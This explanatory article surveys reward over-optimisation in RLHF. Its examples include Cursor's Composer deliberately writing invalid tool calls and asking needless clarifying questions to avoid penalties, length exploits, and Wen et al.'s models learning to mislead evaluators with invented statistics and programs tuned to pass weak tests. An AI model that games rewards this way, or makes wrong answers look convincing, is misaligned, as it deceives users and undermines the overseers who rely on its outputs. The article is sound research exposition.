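A developer's computer is much easier to simulate than the developer, so in 2026 Cursor also trained Composer on real use, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs tests to catch regressions and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data comes from the version being trained.

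Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. Edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. One involved tool calls, which Composer must write in the correct format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to write invalid calls on purpose on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by including those examples in training as negative examples.

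In the other, subtler exploit, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and a question contained no code that could be penalised. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking worse than attempting a risky edit. The share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this while monitoring the model and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

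Both exploits resemble Tab's option of showing nothing. Tab should show nothing when a suggestion will probably fail, because the developer can keep typing. But if Composer avoids fixing a bug, the developer who asked still needs the fix, and the original reward didn't account for that.

### What a kept edit shows

A developer may keep an edit because it is correct, because they never read it, or because removing it would be too much work. Suppose Composer writes the insecure version of `order_ids` from the previous section. It returns the right orders, so the developer keeps it. By the following week, other functions depend on it, so a developer who notices the security hole may patch around it instead of replacing the function. A reward based on whether edits persist would count the insecure edit as a success.

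Developers may also delete good edits, for example because they tried two designs and kept one, or because a manager cancelled the feature. These deletions add noise, but with enough users they should affect both sides of an A/B test about equally. Errors that users don't notice are more harmful, because training can systematically favour code that looks right.

Accepting a Tab suggestion is a quick judgement, like the seven-second choices in *Copilot Arena*. It is probably good evidence that Tab predicted what the developer was about to type, but much weaker evidence that the code is secure or easy to maintain.

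Users may send fewer dissatisfied messages because they are happier, or because they give up and fix the code by hand. The persistence of edits can also rise if the model attempts only easy ones, so it has to be interpreted together with how often the model edits and how difficult the tasks are.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder, because real users notice when a model fails to do what they need. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. This is convincing for failures that users can see, such as broken tool calls and endless questions, both of which Cursor found and fixed. But users won't complain about a hidden security hole, at least until someone exploits it.

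The fast training cycle makes this harder to correct. According to the same post, Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. That is long enough to learn that a developer undid a change, but too short to learn that the change slowed the next month's work. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent and more informative as agents take on longer tasks, because users will then judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

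All these results come from Cursor's tests of its own products, and the company doesn't give sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates. If, for example, 80% of edits persisted before and the 2.28% is a relative increase, the new rate would be about 82%. That could matter across millions of edits, but outsiders can't check whether the additional edits that persisted were better code or just code that nobody removed.

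## When a higher reward stops meaning better output

Composer's broken tool calls and needless questions raised its reward without helping anyone. Training against a reward model can likewise lead to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising but the outputs stop improving or get worse. Many papers call this reward hacking.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) sorts the faults of RLHF by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the training of the policy. It calls a fault tractable if better methods within RLHF could deal with it, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. The table gives some of the paper's examples.

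| Where the fault arises | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Careless mistakes; unrepresentative raters | People judge difficult tasks badly, and a model can mislead them |
| Reward model | Testing reward models is difficult and expensive | One score can't represent people who want different things; optimising an imperfect score leads to reward hacking |
| Policy training | Unstable training; less varied outputs | A policy can behave badly in new situations even if every training reward was correct |

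"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" classifies four of the five reward model faults it lists as fundamental rather than tractable, compared with six of the other eighteen faults. It describes the line between the two categories as soft, and a fundamental fault can still be reduced.

### A reward model in place of people

Measuring over-optimisation directly would take a huge number of human judgements, because researchers need to know the true quality of the outputs at many points during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, marking the higher-scoring output in each pair as the preferred one.

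The researchers used 90% of these labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty. The gold model scored the results, but its scores were not used in the optimisation. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

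One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, the proxy's highest-scoring answer was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. With 100 draws, the highest-scoring answer was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model.

With 30,000 draws, the proxy scored a description of a pothole highest. The gold model gave it 0.55, more than it gave the sponge, so the gold model makes mistakes too. The experiment measures only how far a proxy departs from the model that labelled its data, not any gap between those labels and what people want.

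### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas describe the average gold score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let $a$ and $b$ be constants fitted to each proxy. Then

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constant $a$ describes how fast the gold score improves at first, and $b$ how strongly further optimisation works against it. For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is $a - 2bd$. Setting this to zero puts the peak at

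$$d = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

The gold score peaks at a distance of $d = a/2b$, which a caption in the paper mislabels as the maximum score. It returns to its starting value at $d = a/b$, which is twice the distance of the peak and four times its KL divergence.

The KL divergence of best-of-n depends only on the number of draws:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

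If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.25, the peak is at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 147 draws.

| Draws | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Best-of-n gets most of the available gain with ten draws. It would lose all of that gain only at about 24 million draws, so it is fairly safe in ordinary use.

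For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, with a height of $b\,e^{a/b - 1}$. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at the very start of training, so it can't be right there. The best-of-n formula has stronger support. Gao and colleagues chose it using results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

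Larger proxies reached higher peaks, as did proxies trained on more data, although they learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, which suggests that the larger policy was no better at exploiting the proxy's mistakes. Because only two sizes were compared, this is weak evidence about much larger models.

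PPO also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to pass it, so a KL limit that suits one method may be quite wrong for the other.

### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy explains part of the pattern. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Choosing outputs with high scores then partly means choosing lucky noise. For each extra point of proxy score, the expected gain in gold score is

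$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, the gold score rises by one point for every two-point rise in the proxy score. The proxy score overstates the improvement, but the gold score never falls.

Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to score longer answers higher. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any the proxy was trained on, and at those lengths longer answers are no longer better.

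### How much optimisation the data supports

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one by treating the quality of outputs as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ outputs, and the labels carry no information about any others. The best of $N$ such draws is on average no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$ above the mean, which limits what even perfect use of the data can achieve. A KL limit of $K$ also restricts the gain, to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Together,

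$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all outputs that are relevant to a given prompt.

The paper recommends raising $K$ in line with $\log(pM)$. With ten times as many comparisons, the recommended $K$ rises by about 2.3 units of KL divergence, which for best-of-n means about ten times as many draws.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. But plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the main result that extra comparisons bring steeply diminishing returns. The researchers selected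 or reweighted outputs from a fixed policy, and they leave tests with real policy training and human preferences to future work.

### The same pattern without a reward model

DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use the same probability ratios in different loss functions. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, using seven values of beta. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against the dataset's own.

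Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. When beta was small, the models often did best after a quarter of the data and got worse with further training. The smallest model over-optimised almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well.

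The researchers blame the weakness that Xu and colleagues described, which lets probability move to outputs that no rater compared. This can happen easily when the preference data is contradictory. Suppose one rater prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. The loss is equally low for a policy that writes A half the time and B half the time and for one that almost always writes C, an output that isn't in the data.

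Developers can't tell from the training statistics when a higher reward stops meaning better output. Among models of the same size, accuracy at predicting the preferred summary was not clearly related to the win rate. To stop training at the right moment, developers have to judge actual outputs.

### Length

Writing longer output is the exploit that researchers have measured most carefully. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal et al. (2023) trained Llama 7B models with PPO on three sets of comparisons: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and pairs of conversational replies written by a model, with one reply intended to be better than the other (RLCD).

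The outputs became longer in all three cases. To see how much of the higher reward came from length, the researchers sorted outputs by length into 20-token bands and measured how much the reward had risen within each band. They also ran PPO with a reward that depended only on length and peaked at a chosen target. The last two columns of the table show win rates against the supervised model, as judged by AI models.

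| Comparisons | Average tokens, before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, ordinary PPO | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is a rough estimate because few outputs from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, the figure was 15%.

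The length-only reward did as well as a reward model trained on real comparisons. A preference for long answers among the AI judges may contribute to this result but can't fully explain it. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight outputs from the supervised model won only 48% of comparisons, even though these outputs were longer than those from the model trained on length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding, so the model had to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive. Without the penalty, its win rate fell from 56% to 53%.

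The bias toward length was hard to remove. Balancing the WebGPT data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13. But it also lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, so the model had learned little besides length. Subtracting a penalty for length from the reward made training fail on two of the three datasets. The models were small and the public datasets were noisy, and a reward model trained on better comparisons would probably learn more than length.

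### Correcting the rankings

A benchmark that rewards length can also mislead a developer. On the original AlpacaEval, a version of GPT-4 scored 22.9% when its prompt asked for concise answers and 64.3% when it asked for as much detail as possible. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrected for this by fitting a regression that predicts the AI judge's choice from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the request. Setting the length difference to zero and recalculating the win rate narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

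The correction also raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's human rankings from 0.94 to 0.98. Those rankings had no length correction at the time, so the AI judge was apparently more biased toward long answers than human voters were. Open models trained with RLHF dropped the most places, which fits the suspicion that their developers had been exploiting this bias.

Human voters care about style too. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, August 2024) added length, headers, bold text and lists as controls to the Bradley-Terry model behind the rankings. With these controls, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length had by far the largest effect of the four. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) extended the method to emojis and emotional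 tone.

These corrections can remove real quality along with style. If working through a problem step by step makes an answer longer and more accurate, the regression may attribute the effect of accuracy to length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest randomised trials as a better test.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

A reward can also favour something nobody thought to measure. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models started mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming, but the habit grew with GPT-5.4.

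OpenAI traced the goblin mentions to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses contained about 78 times as many, on average, as other responses. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, a training reward meant to encourage Nerdy's playful style tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other outputs for the same task.

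The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But as creature words became more common in those outputs, they increased by nearly the same proportion in outputs without that prompt. OpenAI also reused model outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which could reinforce the habit. Its data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

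OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company also added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction was never to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

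No benchmark score fell, and a single mention of a goblin in an answer does no harm. A KL penalty would have done little to stop the word from spreading. Suppose a word goes from appearing in one response in 10,000 to one in 100. If nothing else changes, this adds only about 0.04 to the KL divergence, so even a small reward for the word would outweigh the penalty. OpenAI found the cause by comparing outputs with and without the word, which was possible only because people had already noticed the word.

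### Staying close to the reference model

The KL penalty is the standard defence against over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like early stopping. With the penalty, PPO stopped drifting sooner. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score about the same. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

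Stopping early helps if a developer knows when to stop, but real training has no gold score to show the peak. A limit that is too loose allows over-optimisation, and one that is too tight gives up real improvement. Collecting fresh comparisons and refitting the reward model can move the peak further out. By Gao and colleagues' formula, covering the same distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds instead of one adds $b\,d \log k$ to the gold score, if $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round.

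### Several reward models at once

Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust outputs on which they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

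Suppose the five models score one explanation of opportunity cost 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and another 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 5.0. The second has the higher average, 1.2 against 1.0, because one model mistakenly gave it 5.0. Both cautious methods pick the first explanation. Its lowest score is 0.9, against 0.1 for the second, and subtracting half the variance from each average leaves almost 1.0 for the first and −0.61 for the second.

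The experiments used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and reversed 25% of the labels to simulate disagreement between raters. With best-of-n, the two cautious methods showed no over-optimisation at up to 12,500 samples, while averaging did when the labels were noisy. All three improved the final gold score, by up to about 75% with noisy labels. With PPO, the cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty (a beta of 0.01) to prevent over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a beta of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

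Five reward models take more compute to run than one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the compute needed by putting three scoring layers on one shared network, which achieved gold scores similar to those of three separate models.

Disagreement between reward models reveals only the errors they don't share. If raters preferred long answers, all five models will probably learn to prefer them too, and their agreement will make the biased scores look trustworthy.

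### Planning for a wrong reward

Robust optimisation assumes that the reward model may be wrong by a limited amount. The usual version chooses the policy with the highest average reward under the worst error within that limit. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this is too cautious. They instead minimise the worst-case regret, which is how much worse the policy does than the best policy for the true rewards.

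Of the three earlier replies, the reward model scores A at 0, B at 1 and C at 2. Suppose its errors across the three could add up to 2 points, and there is no KL penalty.

| Aim | A | B | C | Average predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted reward | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 |
| Best worst-case reward | 0% | 50% | 50% | 1.50 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 0% | 25% | 75% | 1.75 |

The worst-case method splits its choices evenly between B and C, even though the reward model scores C higher. The regret-minimising method also hedges, but it relies more on the reward model's ranking.

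A real policy has too many possible outputs for this calculation, so Wang and colleagues approximate it by adding a bonus to the rewards in GRPO. They also assume that errors grow as the policy moves away from the reference model. They tested the method on a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, using a separate reward model as the gold standard. The table shows each method's highest gold score, measured as improvement over the starting policy and averaged over five runs.

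| Method | Peak gold score |
|---|---|
| Lowest worst-case regret | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Ensemble, average minus variance | 1.00 |
| Ensemble, average | 0.94 |
| Best worst-case reward | 0.79 |

Both ensembles did worse than ordinary PPO, which seems to contradict Coste and colleagues. But Wang and colleagues compared peak scores, which a late decline does not lower, whereas Coste and colleagues compared scores at the end of training. Wang and colleagues also trained without a KL penalty, which Coste and colleagues had found ensembles needed to prevent over-optimisation under PPO.

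The regret method reached a higher peak, but its gold score could still fall when the policy drifted too far. It also needs an estimate of how wrong the proxy reward model might be. Wang and colleagues estimated this by comparing the proxy with a stronger reward model on a small set of outputs. A developer already training with the best reward model available would need to compare it with human judgements instead.

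## Wrong answers that evaluators accept

People can catch a reward model's mistakes only when their own judgements are right. Raters approve some wrong answers, and a reward model that copies their judgements perfectly will give those answers high scores.

### Correctness, approval and predicted approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between what is correct, what a person approves, and what the training reward predicts a person will approve. The last column shows how they measured each one for programs.

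| Quantity | Meaning | Measure for programs |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The output does what the user asked | All the dataset's unit tests, about 34 per problem |
| Approval | A person accepts the output | A student's verdict within ten minutes |
| Predicted approval | The score that training raises | The two easiest unit tests |

Gao and colleagues measured how over-optimisation opens a gap between predicted approval and the judgements it is meant to predict. Collecting more comparisons can narrow that gap, but not the gap between approval and correctness, because the new comparisons contain the same human mistakes.

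Suppose a model can't solve a certain problem. 80% of its attempts are obviously wrong, and raters approve 10% of those. The other 20% are wrong but look right, and raters approve 90% of them. The reward model predicts these approval rates exactly and uses them as scores. At a beta of 0.2, the best policy raises the share of convincing attempts from 20% to 93%. Approval rises from 26% to 85%, although every attempt is still wrong.

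If the model could sometimes solve the problem and raters recognised the solutions, the same training would make correct answers more common. This is presumably part of why InstructGPT became more truthful. The risk of raters accepting wrong answers is greatest when the model is often wrong and its errors are hard to see, or when something irrelevant, such as assertive wording, hides them.

### Questions and programs

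Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions, Llama 2 7B chose between two answers about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In APPS, DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote Python programs for algorithm problems. They trained both models with supervised fine-tuning followed by PPO.

The question-answering experiments used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena.

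Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged answers to 250 questions. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged programs written for 250 programming problems. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after PPO.

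| Setting | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any setting. The last column compares the two versions of the model only on problems that both got wrong. False acceptance rose by as much as 24.1 points on questions and by 18.3 points on programs. After training with the task-specific reward, the evaluators were less accurate than random guessing, although some of their errors came from a rule that counted "not sure" as rejecting the answer.

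Carelessness doesn't explain the increase in errors. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions before and after PPO. They spent slightly longer on programs after PPO (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Nine of the ten programmers made more errors after PPO, as did over 70% of the evaluators in each question setting.

### How the wrong answers became convincing

Both the original and trained versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. In one example about open-access journals, it supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Its arguments were also more consistent than those of the original model, which sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, making its errors easier to notice.

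The trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the original model's wrong programs usually failed the first test. For one problem, the trained model's program passed every evaluator's test but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, but the evaluator recognized that it was wrong.

The trained model's programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied on tests instead, and the programs could pass simple ones. The programs also had fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators tended to look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

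As a check, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for actual correctness, measured against the right answer or the full set of tests. Correctness rose, and the models misled evaluators far less. Convincing errors therefore depend on the reward, not just on PPO.

They also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activations. The method worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on their own model.

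### How far to trust the result

Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they used tests instead. After observing that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.49 for the full set of tests. The correlation between one evaluator and another was 0.63.

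The two tests were therefore quite a good proxy for a hurried evaluator. But they were also a verifiable reward with very poor coverage, and a model trained on easy tests would be expected to pass them. The programs also passed tests that evaluators wrote themselves and the model had never seen, which is more informative.

The question-answering result has a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut each passage so short that the model could not have answered about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models didn't receive the passage at all. The model was therefore in much the same position as in the example above, where it couldn't find the right answer and could only make its wrong ones more persuasive.

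A repeat of the experiment with the general reward gave the full passage to both the model being trained and the reward model, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can handle longer text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When Llama 3.1 instead received a shortened passage and the reward model received none, as in the original setup, accuracy stayed close to guessing, so access to the full passage accounts for most of the improvement. However, the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, which suggests that it also depended on other details of the setup.

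This failed replication covers one of the three settings and includes no human evaluators, so it can't show whether the better-informed model's remaining errors were unusually convincing. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the missing passages as realistic, because people with little time can't check long articles either. That reasonably describes some raters, but it doesn't justify hiding the passage from the model that has to answer, so the QuALITY figures are poor evidence about ordinary RLHF.

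The programming result is more reliable, though Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. The experiment shows that this failure can happen, but with ten evaluators and a 7-billion-parameter model, it gives little idea of how often the failure happens in a large developer's training.

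*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that satisfaction ratings and misleading language both rose after RLHF. More than 80% of the model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. On a test of political neutrality, vague "weasel words" rose by around 9.8% and unverified claims by 4.2%. However, a careful reader wouldn't necessarily accept a vague answer as correct.

### A model that looks for bugs

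The main reply to this concern is that evaluators can have help. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that takes a question and an answer, quotes the parts of the answer it marks as faulty and explains why. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a function that should open files only inside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked that the path started with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name, such as `/safedir2`, would also pass.

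CriticGPT learned from human preferences too, so raters could have rewarded convincing but mistaken criticism. To reduce this risk, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe them. The same contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew about one bug, they could easily tell which critiques had found it. OpenAI also asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts.

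The contractors who reviewed code without help came from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data. They had a median of five years of Python experience, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs, and contractors preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

OpenAI has given two conflicting descriptions of the commonly cited 63% preference rate for critiques of ChatGPT's naturally occurring errors. The abstract of the CriticGPT paper reports it as how often model critiques were preferred over human ones, while OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports it as how often CriticGPT's critiques were preferred over ChatGPT's.

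CriticGPT also invented bugs and flagged trivial problems much more often than people did. Longer critiques included more real bugs and more imaginary ones. OpenAI therefore generated 28 candidate critiques and chose among them using a reward model's score plus an adjustable bonus for each problem raised. With a larger bonus, the chosen critiques catch more bugs but also contain more false alarms.

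Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone, and their critiques contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. Other contractors preferred the assisted critiques to unassisted ones more than 60% of the time. But the assisted critiques contained more invented bugs than the unassisted ones, and OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabelled answers after reading about a bug that didn't exist.

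McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of them not about code. When the critic reported a problem, a person checked the answer again, and in 24% of cases the critique led them to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The fourfold difference probably overstates the benefit, because the 24% appears to cover only answers that the critic had already flagged. Some reviewers may also have believed mistaken critiques.

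OpenAI didn't train a language model on the improved judgements, because running separate training programmes with and without critiques was too expensive. The researchers assume that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but warn that critics could add consistent new biases to the labels.

### When the helper is wrong

Later experiments suggest that AI help can narrow what people look for. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of programs with planted faults. Those who started from a GPT-4 review kept 89% of the issues it raised and concentrated on the lines it mentioned. They reported more minor issues than developers working alone, but not a greater number of severe ones. Starting from a review saved no time, even when the researchers secretly supplied one that listed every planted fault, because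 the developers still had to check each comment.

What an AI assistant shows raters also affects their accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The assistant did better than people overall, but worse on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. On those sentences, unassisted raters were right 69.3% of the time. Showing raters search results and quoted evidence raised this to 73.3%. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict helped more when the assistant was right, but made raters significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

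Showing raters evidence no longer helped in a later round, after the rater pool had gained practice. By then, showing them the full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate overall. An assistant that helps new raters may therefore need to be redesigned or removed as they improve.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including factual questions and plans for AI agents. One assistant offered three possible answers with reasons, and another split the task into smaller questions and filled in most of the answers. The table shows how often the majority or most common answer among three raters was correct.

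| Assistance | All items, unassisted | All items, assisted | Items the AI got wrong, unassisted | Items the AI got wrong, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers | 62.5% | 61.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions | 62.5% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

With the second method, raters were slightly more accurate overall but much worse at correcting the AI. The comparison wasn't a randomised trial, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Average accuracy alone would have hidden the loss. The loss matters more for RLHF than the average suggests, because human judgement adds most where the model is wrong. If assisted raters repeat an assistant's error, the reward model learns it as a human preference.

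Shi and colleagues suggest giving people evidence or tests they can check themselves. For the `/safedir` function, a critic could supply the path `/safedir2/secrets.txt` and let the rater see whether the file opens. The rater then has to trust the result of running the code, but not the critic's opinion.

On short programs, current AI reviewers rarely accept buggy code, and false alarms are now the larger problem. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) found that reviewers accepted 1.0% of buggy benchmark programs when asked only for a verdict, and 0.8% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. For a set of 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, the paper projects that verdict-only review would reject 9.9 of the buggy programs and 3.3 of the correct ones. Asking for explanations and fixes would raise the number of correct programs rejected to 5.3.

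### Programs too long to read

CriticGPT's contractors needed about 50 minutes to review short pieces of code. An agent may change dozens of files in one task, and a rater who can't read them all will probably rely on the agent's summary and on whether the tests pass. If the agent wrote both the summary and the tests, training it on the rater's approval can improve the summary and weaken the tests without improving the program.

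OpenAI has since built a reviewer for larger projects. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), the company says CriticGPT was unsuitable for practical use. The newer reviewer can search the whole project and run code. In tests with GPT-5, the reviewer found more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms with this access than when it received only the changed lines.

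OpenAI designed the deployed reviewer to stay silent unless a comment is likely to be worth a developer's time. It describes the value of a comment as

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is worth making if it has more than a 29% chance of being correct. OpenAI lets automated checks during training raise more false alarms in order to catch more errors, since no developer has to read their comments.

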